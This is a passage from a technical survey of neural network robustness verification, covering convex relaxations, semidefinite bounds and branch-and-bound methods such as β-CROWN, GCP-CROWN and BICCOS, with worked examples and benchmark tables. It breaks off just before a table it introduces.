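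| Training and radius | Attack | MILP, lower to upper | LP-ALL | Wong and Kolter's dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18% to 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Normal, 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Against the dual bound, 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The MILP solver left some images undecided within its limit of an hour per problem, so the true error of the first three networks is uncertain. But in the second row it proved that the error is at most 34.37%, so at least 27 points of LP-ALL's figure come from the relaxation. Solving the relaxation exactly removed only about ten points from the figure given by a single backward pass.

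Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest radius each method could certify, on ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the attack succeeded only at radii 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified ones. Training against the dual bound brought this ratio below 1.5. The barrier is therefore less of a problem for anyone who can choose how to train the network.

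A tighter method has to drop one of the family's assumptions. The family relaxes each activation as a function of its pre-activation alone, without using the inputs that produced it. It confines the pre-activations of a layer to a box. It also puts both states of every unstable neuron into one convex problem, whereas branch and bound treats them as separate cases.

### Relaxing a neuron over all its inputs

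Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, drop the first assumption. They still treat one neuron at a time, but take the convex hull of its output over the box of inputs that feed it.

In the small network, neuron a's false output of 1 is the average of its true outputs at a = −2 and a = 2, which occur at the inputs (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The midpoint of these inputs is (0, 0). The relaxed worst case is at (1, −1), where a is also 0, but this input is a corner of the square and so isn't the midpoint of any two other inputs. The hull over the inputs therefore allows only the true output there, which is 0.

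In formulas, the new limits on neuron a are

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₁ and ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂.

The top edge of the triangle, a/2 + 1, is the average of the two. Using the limit with x₂ for neuron a and keeping the old top edge for neuron b gives

m ≥ 4.5 − (1 + x₂) − 2·(b/2 + 1) = 1.5 − x₁ ≥ 0.5.

This is the exact worst case, so one extra inequality certifies the network.

For a general neuron with weights wᵢ, let pᵢ be the end of input i's range that lowers the pre-activation, and let qᵢ be the end that raises it. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at pᵢ and all others are at qᵢ. Each inequality comes from a set I and one further input h for which ℓ(I) is at least 0 but becomes negative when h joins the set:

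y ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ) + ℓ(I)·(x_h − p_h)/(q_h − p_h),

where the sum runs over I. With y ≥ 0, y ≥ h and the limits on the inputs (h in y ≥ h being the pre-activation, as before), these inequalities describe the hull exactly. Anderson and colleagues had earlier described the same region using one extra variable per neuron, in a formulation for MILP solvers.

A neuron with 100 inputs can have about 5 × 10³⁰ of these inequalities, far too many to list. But a program only needs the one that the current solution violates most, and a short procedure finds it. The program sorts the inputs by how far each has moved from pᵢ towards qᵢ, as a fraction of its range. It then adds them to I in that order, stopping before the first input that would make ℓ(I) negative. That input is h. At (1, −1), input x₂ is at its lower end and enters I first, which gives 1 + x₂. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show that a refined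 version takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

They built two verifiers on this procedure. OptC2V solves the triangle-relaxed linear program, adds the most violated inequality at each earlier neuron and solves again, for three rounds. FastC2V runs DeepPoly's backward pass, reconstructs the relaxed solution, replaces the upper line at each neuron where that solution violates a new inequality, and runs the pass again. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 images each method proved robust and its average time per image. The last column counts the images on which an attack failed.

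| Network and radius | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle linear program | OptC2V | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100, 0.026 | 160 (0.7 s) | 279 (8.7 s) | 201 (51 s) | 429 (137 s) | 842 |
| MNIST 9×200, 0.015 | 259 (5.6 s) | 392 (57 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 911 |
| MNIST ConvBig, 0.3 | 652 (7.4 s) | 691 (16 s) | 743 (25 s) | 771 (102 s) | 831 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, 2/255 | 359 (2.8 s) | 390 (15 s) | 373 (38 s) | 398 (105 s) | 482 |

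On six of the seven networks tested, FastC2V proved more images robust with one well-chosen line per neuron than the linear program did by solving the triangle relaxation exactly. It was also faster on all seven. On the 9×200 network, however, even OptC2V left 383 images undecided, neither proved robust nor broken by the attack.

### Adding multipliers as they are needed

OptC2V depends on a general-purpose linear-programming solver, which is slow on large networks. The dual of the tighter relaxation could be solved on a graphics processor, but it has one multiplier for every inequality, which is too many to store. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) presents a solver called Active Set that stores only a few of the multipliers and sets the rest to zero, which keeps the bound valid.

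Active Set starts with the multipliers of the triangle relaxation and improves them by following supergradients. Periodically, it takes the inputs and outputs that minimize the current Lagrangian, finds the most violated inequality for each neuron, and adds a multiplier for it. In the small network, the triangle's multipliers give a bound of −0.5, and the search at (1, −1) finds the limit 1 + x₂ for neuron a. If the solver moves a share t of neuron a's weight from the triangle's top edge to this limit, the bound becomes t − 0.5, so the proof is complete once t exceeds 0.5.

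Memory use grows with the number of stored inequalities, since each one needs a record of which inputs are in I. De Palma and colleagues therefore offer a second solver, Saddle Point. Its memory use stays proportional to the size of the network, but it may search a smaller set of multipliers. They report that both solvers give better bounds than off-the-shelf software in a tenth of the time. They also point out that Anderson's formulation can be looser than the triangle relaxation because it leaves out the separate pre-activation bounds.

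### What joint relaxations of many neurons can prove

Other methods constrain several neurons of a layer together. One of them, kPoly, proved fewer images robust than OptC2V on five of the seven networks above, but it relaxes groups of only a few neurons. Larger groups give tighter bounds, so experiments alone can't show whether the approach has a limit.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that a convex relaxation can fail to give the exact worst case even if it computes the exact convex hull of each layer, with all its neurons together. This ideal relaxation is exact for a network with a single hidden layer, because the margin is linear in that layer's outputs, but it can be inexact when there is a second hidden layer.

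Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first hidden layer with outputs

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| from the first layer's outputs u₁ and u₂. The first layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1), because its outputs sum to at most 1 whenever both are positive. The true minimum of the final output is 1. Any convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains (1, 1), where the final output is 0. A relaxation that passes only a convex region to the next layer therefore can't give a lower bound above 0.

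Scaling up the output weights makes this error arbitrarily large. Relaxing several consecutive layers together doesn't remove the problem. Mao and colleagues separate the two halves of the network with layers that only copy their inputs, adding enough of them that no group of layers relaxed together spans both halves. They show that relaxing any fixed fraction of the layers together, as long as it is below 100%, still gives arbitrarily large errors on some networks. They call this the universal convex barrier. The results extend to sigmoid and tanh, and the proofs have been checked by computer in Lean.

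Joint relaxations can provably give exact bounds where the triangle relaxation cannot. For example, the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its maximum is 1. The triangle gives a bound of 1.5. A relaxation that includes the neuron's inputs has the constraint ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which gives exactly 1. Earlier work showed that the triangle is inexact for every ReLU network that computes this function. By contrast, every ReLU network has an equivalent version on which the ideal layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. This isn't practical, because constructing that version requires already knowing the exact bounds.

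Splitting the problem into cases makes the bound exact again. The ideal relaxation never needs more cases than a single-neuron relaxation, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. This theorem assumes that the single-neuron search continues until every neuron is stable. In practice, a verifier stops splitting a case as soon as its bound is positive, so the theorem predicts running times poorly.

### ReLU in quadratic form

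Semidefinite bounds relate neurons through their products. They begin with an exact description of y = ReLU(h) by three conditions:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ h
- y·(y − h) ≤ 0

The first two constraints make both factors of the product non-negative, so the third forces one of them to be zero. Therefore y equals 0 or h, whichever is larger. The limits on a variable can also take this form, since l ≤ x ≤ u is equivalent to (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0.

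These quadratic conditions are linear in the entries of a lifted matrix P. For the small network, let v = (1, x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are the outputs of neurons a and b. Then P = vvᵀ is the 5-by-5 table of all products of two entries of v. The requirement that P have the form vvᵀ is not convex, so the semidefinite relaxation replaces it with the weaker requirement that P have no negative eigenvalues.

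For a hand-checked dual bound, add each quadratic condition to the margin with a non-negative multiplier. With multipliers of 1 for the neurons, 1.25 for x₁² ≤ 1 and 0.75 for x₂² ≤ 1, the Lagrangian is

L = 4.5 − y₁ − 2y₂ + y₁(y₁ − a) + y₂(y₂ − b) + 1.25(x₁² − 1) + 0.75(x₂² − 1).

None of the added terms is positive at values the network can produce, so L never exceeds the margin there. Completing the squares gives

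L = 0.25 + (y₁ − (1 + a)/2)² + (y₂ − (2 + b)/2)² + 0.75(x₁ − 1)² + 0.25(x₂ + 1)².

The margin is therefore at least 0.25, which certifies the network. The proof works because it uses the relation a² + b² = 2x₁² + 2x₂² ≤ 4, which excludes the corner a = b = 2 of the box and is unavailable to the triangle relaxation.

### From a matrix to an eigenvalue

In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues solved this relaxation for deep networks with an interior-point solver. The solver's running time grows with the sixth power of the number of neurons and its memory use with the fourth, so a network with 10,000 activations would need about 10 petabytes of memory. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) replaced the solver with a search over multipliers that never stores the matrix.

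They rescale all N variables to lie between −1 and 1. For any multipliers, the Lagrangian is a quadratic function, which can be written as

L = c + ½·wᵀMw, with w = (1, x).

Here x holds all the variables, and the constant c and the matrix M depend on the multipliers. If θ is the smallest eigenvalue of M, then wᵀMw is at least θ times the squared length of w. That squared length is at most N + 1, so

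L ≥ c + ½·(N + 1)·min(θ, 0).

The only remaining constraint is that the multipliers be non-negative. The full method also adds a non-negative number κᵢ to each diagonal entry of M and subtracts half the sum of these numbers from the bound. This lets the program apply more of the correction to the variables that require it.

Each step of the search needs the eigenvector for θ. The Lanczos algorithm approximates it by multiplying M by vectors, and each multiplication takes about as much computation as a few passes through the network. An approximate eigenvalue may be too high, which would make the bound invalid. Dathathri and colleagues therefore compute the final eigenvalue with a standard full decomposition. On a large convolutional network this takes five minutes, compared with 0.2 seconds for a Lanczos estimate.

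They tested the method on 500 images per network. None of these four networks had been trained for verification:

| Network and radius | Activations | Accuracy under attack | Semidefinite dual | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 0.1 | about 1,000 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 26.6% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 0.1 | about 10,000 | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 2/255 | about 10,000 | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
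| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional, 2/255 | about 20,000 | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

In 2020 these were by far the best guarantees for verification-agnostic networks of this size. Computing them took up to 15 minutes per problem on the fully connected networks and up to three hours on the convolutional ones. The gap between verified accuracy and accuracy under attack was 13 points on the smaller CIFAR-10 network and 31 on the larger, and Dathathri and colleagues saw it widen in preliminary tests on bigger networks. Some of the tightness also came from replacing interval bounds on the inner layers with CROWN's, which closed most of the gap on the fully connected networks.

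The method handles quadratic functions, so it can certify properties that linear programs can only approximate. On a network that generates digit images from a short code, it bounded the squared reconstruction error for changes to the code about 50 times as large as interval bounds could handle.

### Doubly non-negative relaxations

The semidefinite relaxation still allows the product of two ReLU outputs to be negative, which is impossible because neither output can be negative. The relaxation requires the matrix of products to have no negative eigenvalues, but such a matrix can still have negative entries. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) studies the relaxation that rules out these negative entries.

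Each pre-activation h can be written as y − v, where y ≥ 0 is the ReLU's output, v ≥ 0 is the amount by which h falls below zero, and y·v = 0. In 2022 Brown and colleagues proved that the lifted problem is exact if its matrix can be written as BBᵀ, where B has no negative entries. Even testing whether a matrix has this form is NP-hard. The doubly non-negative relaxation replaces this requirement with two conditions that it implies, that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues and no negative entries.

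Zhang and colleagues look for a solution of the form YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns, which greatly reduces the number of variables. The reduced problem is not convex, so a solver may stop at a local minimum above the global one, whose value is then not a lower bound on the margin. A second program must confirm the result by finding multipliers that give a certificate matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Many sets of multipliers fit the same solution, but only some give a certificate, so the program searches for the set that makes the matrix's smallest eigenvalue as large as possible.

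The two-column method matched the MILP answer in 95% of cases on random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output. The relaxation itself was exact in all but two cases across all the wider and deeper networks tested, while the ordinary semidefinite bounds grew looser as network size increased. These networks are tiny, though. Ten hidden neurons have at most 1,024 on/off patterns, few enough for a computer to enumerate.

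Solving the relaxation directly exhausted memory at 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. The two-column version continued past that size, and its running time grew far more slowly, but finding a certificate requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original. A usable verifier needs both steps, and Zhang and colleagues leave a faster certificate search to future work. They also say it is unknown whether the relaxation stays nearly exact on larger, trained networks.

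### SDP-CROWN

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps only as much of the semidefinite relaxation as bound propagation can handle. It is designed for perturbations within a Euclidean ball, where a box around the pre-activations is an especially loose bound. It adds one parameter per layer, while a full semidefinite relaxation adds n² for a layer with n neurons.

Suppose the pre-activations z lie within distance ρ of the origin, and the verifier needs a linear lower bound on the sum of cᵢ·ReLU(zᵢ), with slopes gᵢ. Splitting each zᵢ into a positive part and a negative part, of which only one can be nonzero, turns the difference between the sum and the line into

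Σ (cᵢ − gᵢ)·(positive part) + gᵢ·(negative part).

At worst, neuron i contributes eᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ, gᵢ, 0) times its distance from zero. The squares of these distances sum to at most ρ², so the difference is never below −ρ·‖e‖₂, where ‖e‖₂ is the Euclidean length of e. Ordinary bound propagation instead subtracts ρ times the sum of the absolute values of the eᵢ, which can be up to √n times as large. If the ball is not centered at zero, a similar formula holds for any positive value of the extra parameter, and the program searches for the best value.

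If the inputs of the small network fill a disk of radius 1 instead of the square, a and b fill a disk of radius √2. The slopes from the triangles are −0.5 and −1, and the linear part lowers the bound by 1.58. The triangles lower it by another 2.12, to 0.80. SDP-CROWN replaces the 2.12 with √2·√1.25 ≈ 1.58, which raises the bound to 1.34, the exact worst case.

The largest network that Chiu and colleagues tested, a CIFAR-10 classifier, has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. At a Euclidean radius of 8/255, α-CROWN certified 2.5% of images in 47 seconds each, and SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% in 73 seconds each. An attack showed that no method could certify more than 72.5%. But they had trained all their networks to respond weakly to input changes, and a simpler method, which multiplies together limits on how much each layer can stretch its input, certified 47.5% in about a second.

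SDP-CROWN could be compared with a full semidefinite solver only on the smallest network. The full solver certified 53% of 200 images, taking about 18 minutes per image, and SDP-CROWN certified 32.5%, taking 2.5 seconds. The 53% figure needs checking because Chiu and colleagues, in a 2026 follow-up that reuses this network, radius and experimental setup, report that attacks leave at most 50.5% of images robust. If the images are the same, at least five of the full solver's certificates are wrong.

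### Tightness against time as networks grow

The small network suits SDP-CROWN because its weights turn a disk into a disk. Most weight matrices turn a ball into a tilted, stretched ellipsoid, and SDP-CROWN encloses it in one aligned with the axes. In the ellipsoid's narrowest direction, the enclosure can be too wide by the ratio of the matrix's largest stretch to its smallest. The 2026 version keeps the tilted ellipsoid and also optimizes the slopes g, which SDP-CROWN takes from α-CROWN. The table shows the share of images certified by each method without case splits, for Euclidean radii:

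| Network and radius | Limit from attack | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 65,000 neurons, trained for small stretch, 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5% (11 s) | 63.5% (39 s) | 66.5% (8 s) |
| MNIST, adversarially trained, 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% (2 s) | 33% (8 s) | 90.5% (4 s) |
| CIFAR-10, normally trained, 8/255 | 75.5% | 5% (2 s) | 34.5% (7 s) | 51.5% (21 s) |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% (3 s) | 9% (8 s) | 39.5% (25 s) |

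Here the tighter bound is clearly worth the computation it takes. On the last network, β-CROWN took 122 seconds per image, splitting neurons into cases, and certified only 12.5% of images. Adding case splits to the 2026 bound raised its result from 39.5% to 49% and took 49 seconds.

For the l-infinity ball, by contrast, the evidence favors β-CROWN over OptC2V, even though β-CROWN's individual bounds are looser. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested OptC2V on 6×100 and 9×200 networks that appear to be two of those in the ZonoDual comparison. In that comparison, β-CROWN proved 69.9% and 73.5% of images robust in about 100 seconds each. OptC2V proved 42.9% and 52.8%, and its time per image rose from 137 seconds on the smaller network to 3,451 on the larger. The hardware differs, since OptC2V ran on a CPU, but β-CROWN also proved far more images robust.

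## Branch and bound with dual bounds

β-CROWN makes up for its loose bounds by splitting the problem into cases. It is a hybrid verifier, and hybrids combine exact and relaxed reasoning in three main ways:

- An exact search calls a relaxed verifier on each of its cases. This is branch and bound, the approach β-CROWN takes.
- A relaxed analysis calls an exact solver on a few neurons, as ZonoDual does when it passes small groups of neurons to a MILP solver.
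- A sequence of verifiers starts with a relaxed one and sends only the undecided inputs to an exact solver.

Many of the leading verifiers use branch and bound, and most of them compute their bounds with the dual methods described so far.

### The search

For a ReLU network, the search has four steps:

1. Bound the margin over the whole ball. If the bound is positive, the network is robust and the search ends.
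2. Select an open case and an unstable neuron in it. At the start, the only open case is the whole ball.
3. Split the case in two, with the neuron on in one half and off in the other. The neuron is linear in each half, so it no longer needs a triangle.
4. Bound both halves and discard any whose bound is positive. Return to step 2 until no case is open.

The program also runs the network on an input from each case, and the search ends if that input is a counterexample. The lowest bound over the cases is valid for the whole ball, so a search that runs out of time still returns a valid bound.

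The triangle relaxation bounds the small network's margin by −0.5, which proves nothing. Splitting on neuron a gives two cases. When a is on, its output is a itself, and only neuron b needs its top edge:

m ≥ 4.5 − a − 2·(b/2 + 1) = 2.5 − 2x₁ ≥ 0.5.

When a is off, its output is 0:

m ≥ 4.5 − 2·(b/2 + 1) = 2.5 − x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5.

Both bounds are positive, so one split proves the network robust. Splitting on b first takes longer:

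| Case | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|
| b off | 2.5 | discard |
| b on | −0.5 | split on a |
| b on, a on | 0.5 | discard |
| b on, a off | 0.5 | discard |

This proof has three final cases instead of two. On a network with hundreds of unstable neurons, a poor order can produce many times as many cases.

Once every unstable neuron is split, the network is linear in each case, so the search is exact if the verifier can find the network's true minimum within each case. A linear-programming solver can do this, but plain CROWN cannot, because it does not enforce the conditions that define the case. CROWN may therefore return a negative bound even for a combination of on and off neurons that no input can produce. The verifier in Xu and colleagues' *Fast and Complete* had to call a linear-programming solver to rule out such cases.

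The completeness guarantee depends on ReLU having two linear pieces. A program can also split the range of a sigmoid neuron, but no finite number of splits makes the sigmoid linear. Wang and colleagues note that this makes completeness difficult to guarantee. They add that in practice the search usually finishes or times out before splitting every unstable neuron.

### A split as a multiplier

β-CROWN handles the conditions that CROWN ignores by giving each of them a multiplier. Suppose the search is in the case where neuron a is on, so x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, and the backward pass has arrived at the linear function 2x₁ + x₂. Its minimum over the square is −3, at (−1, −1). But a is −2 at that input, which is outside the case.

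The method subtracts β times the condition, for some β ≥ 0:

2x₁ + x₂ − β·(x₁ + x₂) = (2 − β)·x₁ + (1 − β)·x₂.

Inside the case x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the new function never exceeds the old one, and its minimum over the whole square is a valid bound for the case. That minimum is −|2 − β| − |1 − β|:

| β | Bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | −3 |
| 0.5 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 |

At β = 1 only x₁ remains, so the bound is −1. This is the true minimum within the case, since 2x₁ + x₂ equals −1 at (−1, 1). A poor choice such as β = 3 gives a looser but still valid bound.

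Splitting changes the dual network only at the split neurons. A neuron that is on in the current case passes back ν = ν̂ + β instead of ν̂, and one that is off passes back −β instead of 0. Neither still contributes to the relaxation term l·max(ν, 0). A pass with fixed multipliers takes about as long as a CROWN pass, and setting every β to zero gives CROWN's bound. The program improves β and the slopes α together by gradient ascent.

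The multipliers also rule out impossible cases. Suppose the condition were x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3, which no point of the square satisfies. The bound would be 3β − |2 − β| − |1 − β|. For β ≥ 2 this equals β + 3, which grows without limit. The program discards the case as soon as the bound turns positive, so it needs no separate test for impossible cases. If gradient ascent stops too early, the case stays open and wastes time, but the proof remains sound. When every unstable neuron is split, the bound is concave in β, and Wang and colleagues use this to prove that their search is complete without a linear-programming solver.

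### Many cheap bounds or a few tight ones

Each split can double the number of cases, so a bound that takes a thousandth of the time to compute lets the search go about ten levels deeper (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The faster bound is the better choice if ten more levels of splitting tighten the result by more than the slower relaxation would.

β-CROWN saves time wherever it can. After a split, it updates the limits of the split neuron but keeps the old pre-activation bounds for all the others. Wang and colleagues found that recomputing them in every case took too long, and that looser bounds on many more cases worked better on most models. In their experiments the program took 20 gradient steps per case and, on the smaller networks, processed 1,024 cases at once on a single graphics card.

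One experiment compared several searches on 100 properties of a small CIFAR-10 network, with a one-hour time limit per property. BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing the next neuron to split.

| Bound in each case | Branching rule | Average time | Average branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-programming solver | BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| Lagrangian decomposition | BaBSR | 808 s | 195,480 | 20% |
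| Active Set, tighter than the triangle | BaBSR | 382 s | 12,005 | 7% |
| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| Lagrangian decomposition | FSB | 309 s | 38,239 | 7% |
| β-CROWN | FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

With the same branching rule, β-CROWN explored about 500 times as many branches as the search with the linear-programming solver, in a tenth of the time. The solver's bounds were no looser, since it used the same kind of relaxation and the same split conditions. Hardware explains part of the difference, because the solver ran on a CPU. Wang and colleagues also took most of the figures for competing methods from the original publications.

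Faster bounds do not always beat tighter ones, however. Active Set, which uses the tighter single-neuron relaxation described in the previous section, needed a sixteenth as many branches as Lagrangian decomposition and less than half the time. β-CROWN beat Active Set only because its bounds were faster to compute. Wang and colleagues attribute Active Set's disadvantage partly to the difficulty of implementing its relaxation efficiently on a graphics card.

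The multipliers also shorten the search. Xu and colleagues' earlier search, which ran on a graphics card, used CROWN bounds without the split conditions. It took 695 seconds on average and timed out on 17% of the properties. On a deeper network in the same benchmark, it needed 106 seconds and 2,455 branches, compared with 6 seconds and 205 branches for β-CROWN with BaBSR.

De Palma and colleagues built BaDNB, the search in the fifth row, around Lagrangian decomposition. They report that its average verification times were up to 50 times shorter than those of earlier exact verifiers.

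Fast bounds with splitting also outperformed a slow relaxation without it. On an adversarially trained MNIST network at radius 0.3, Dathathri and colleagues' semidefinite dual certified 43.4% of images and took more than 20 hours per image, while β-CROWN certified 70.5% in 21 seconds per image. The advantage was smaller on some CIFAR-10 networks. On one of them, the semidefinite method certified 39.6% and β-CROWN 41.5%. In a comparison of bounds on two networks, β-CROWN's were tighter on all 100 test images after three minutes per image, while the semidefinite method took nearly three hours.

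Two results limit this conclusion. On the small fully connected networks in the ZonoDual comparison, β-CROWN also used a MILP solver to tighten some of the inner bounds, so splitting does not explain its whole advantage there. Over Euclidean balls, β-CROWN certified far fewer images than a tighter relaxation that made no splits, as the previous section described.

### Choosing the neuron to split

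The ideal branching rule would test every unstable neuron and split the one that improves the bound most, but that would require computing two new bounds per candidate. BaBSR instead estimates the improvement from terms the backward pass has already produced. In the dual bound J, each unstable neuron contributes a relaxation term, l·max(ν, 0), and splitting the neuron removes it.

In the small network, the term is −2·0.5 = −1 for neuron a and −2·1 = −2 for neuron b. Choosing b leads to the longer proof, although b looks better by this term alone. The estimate is wrong because removing a neuron's triangle also changes the rest of the calculation, including which input is worst.

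Filtered smart branching (FSB), which De Palma and colleagues introduced, uses the quick estimate only to shortlist neurons. It then computes fast dual bounds for the two halves of each shortlisted split and picks the neuron with the largest improvement. In the small network, splitting on b leaves one half with a bound of −0.5, no better than before, while splitting on a raises the bounds of both halves to 0.5, so FSB picks a.

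When FSB replaced BaBSR for choosing which neuron to split, β-CROWN's average number of branches fell from 509,609 to 208,018 on the network in the table, and the time roughly halved. On the deeper network, where the search was already short, the branches fell from 205 to 41, but the time fell only from 6.1 to 5.7 seconds.

A graph neural network can also learn to choose splits. In the search with the linear-programming solver, replacing BaBSR with such a network reduced the average number of branches from 1,021 to 565 and the time from 2,368 seconds to 1,795. De Palma and colleagues report that FSB performs about as well as learned branching without the long training.

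*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* chooses which neuron to split by examining why the last proof failed. Its method, DRG-BaB, starts from the linear lower bound on the margin and finds the input that minimizes it. This takes almost no time, because each coordinate can be set to whichever end of its range lowers the bound. DRG-BaB then runs the real network on that input. If the margin is positive, the failure came from the relaxation, and the method measures how far each neuron's relaxed output is from its true output at that input. It weights these errors by how strongly the relaxed margin depends on each neuron and splits the neuron with the largest result.

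For the small network, the minimizer is (1, −1), where the relaxed output is wrong only for neuron a. The method therefore splits on a, even though both neurons have the same range and b has twice the output weight.

Rules based on a neuron's range can fail in a similar way. In the paper's example, two neurons with equal output weights have ranges [−2, 18] and [−4, 4]. At the input where the proof fails, their pre-activations are 8 and 0. The top edge of the triangle is 1 above the true output for the wide neuron and 2 above it for the narrow one, so splitting the narrow neuron removes the larger error.

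In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this method gave smaller search trees and shorter running times than established branching rules. A possible weakness is that the minimizer over the whole input box may violate the splits already made, so it can point to an error in a region that the current case excludes. A misclassified minimizer is still a counterexample, however, because it lies in the ball.

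### Adding cuts to the bounds

Both splitting and adding inequalities can remove false points from a relaxation. A cutting plane, or cut, is an inequality that every true solution satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate. General-purpose MILP solvers rely heavily on cuts. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that such solvers, even without branching, could sometimes quickly solve problems on which specialized verifiers ran out of time.

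Their method, GCP-CROWN, accepts cuts that combine pre-activations, outputs and on/off variables from any layers. Each cut gets a non-negative multiplier, and the backward pass adds the cut's coefficients, times that multiplier, to the weights of the neurons involved. The inequality from the previous section that limits ReLU(a) to 1 + x₂ can serve as an example. Since x₂ = (a − b)/2, it becomes a cut on the hidden neurons alone:

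ReLU(a) ≤ 1 + (a − b)/2.

With a multiplier of 1, this cut raises the bound from −0.5 to 0.5, so the search ends without a split.

GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from a MILP solver that runs on the CPU with its own branching turned off, while the GPU runs the branch-and-bound search and uses the cuts as they arrive. Zhang and colleagues report that it was the first verifier to solve every problem in the oval20 benchmark, in under five seconds each on average. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many problems as the best tool of 2021.

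On large networks, the MILP solver may not find any cuts before time runs out. BICCOS, the method in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, takes its cuts from the search itself. Suppose the search has proved the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any remaining counterexample must have at least one of them on, so

z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1,

where z is 1 for an on neuron and 0 for an off one. This inequality also excludes inputs the network really can receive, but only ones already proved safe.

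Such a cut has no effect on the rest of the tree if used directly, because every other case differs from the proved one in at least one split and so already satisfies the inequality. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut. It ranks the splits by how much each one raised the bound, drops some of the least useful, and recomputes the bound. If the proof still succeeds, the remaining splits give a stronger cut, which BICCOS tries to shorten further.

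In the small network, suppose the search splits on b first and then proves the case with b on and a off. The proof also works without the condition on b, since the bound for a off alone is 0.5. The program can therefore rule out counterexamples with a off in every branch.

BICCOS also changes the search order to explore cases with few splits first, because their cuts are more general. It begins by growing several shallow trees that start from different neurons, and a cut from one tree is valid in all of them. After a short time, it keeps only the tree it has expanded most often. BICCOS also corrects GCP-CROWN's original bound formula, which could give incorrect results when a cut contained a neuron that the search had already split.

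On the cifar100 benchmark, whose networks are too large for the MILP solver to help, BICCOS verified 125 problems, against 119 for both β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN. Attacks showed that at most 168 could be verified. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network called CNN-B-Adv, BICCOS reached 54.5% certified accuracy, against 49.0% for GCP-CROWN and 47.5% for β-CROWN. In an ablation, which removes parts of the method to measure their effect, much of the gain on this network came from the search over several trees.

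### Clipping the input region

Cuts and splits improve the final bound, but the pre-activation bounds of most neurons usually keep their initial values. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses the conditions that accumulate during the search to tighten these bounds too, with two methods called complete clipping and relaxed clipping.

Complete clipping improves the limits of one neuron at a time. If a third neuron in the small network's first layer had the pre-activation 2x₁ + x₂, the split a ≥ 0 would raise its lower limit from −3 to −1, by the same calculation as before. The bound −|2 − β| − |1 − β| changes slope only at β = 1 and β = 2, where a coefficient reaches zero. Zhou and colleagues therefore find β by sorting these breakpoints and choosing the best one, instead of taking gradient steps. The result is exact for a single condition. With several conditions, the program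 optimizes one multiplier at a time and keeps the others fixed. In their test, one round took 0.0028 seconds, while Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds and had similar errors.

Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box instead, which improves the bounds on all the neurons at once. For each coordinate, a formula gives the smallest and largest values that a condition allows. The result may be looser than with complete clipping. For example, the condition x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 cannot shrink the square [−1, 1]², because each coordinate can still be −1 when the other is 1.

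A failed proof also provides a condition. The first bound on the small network was

m ≥ 1.5 − 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂.

Wherever the right-hand side is positive, the margin is already proved positive. Only inputs with 1.5 − 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≤ 0 remain open, and they all have x₁ ≥ 2/3 and x₂ ≤ 0. On this smaller box, neuron b ranges over [2/3, 2] and is always on, while neuron a ranges over [−1/3, 1]. A second backward pass gives

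m ≥ 4.5 − (0.75a + 0.25) − 2b = 4.25 − 2.75x₁ + 1.25x₂ ≥ 0.25.

The network is therefore robust, and the proof needed no split.

This way of reusing bounds suits networks with few inputs, where verifiers often split the input box instead of the neurons. Zhou and colleagues measured its effect on three such benchmarks. The times are totals over the verified problems:

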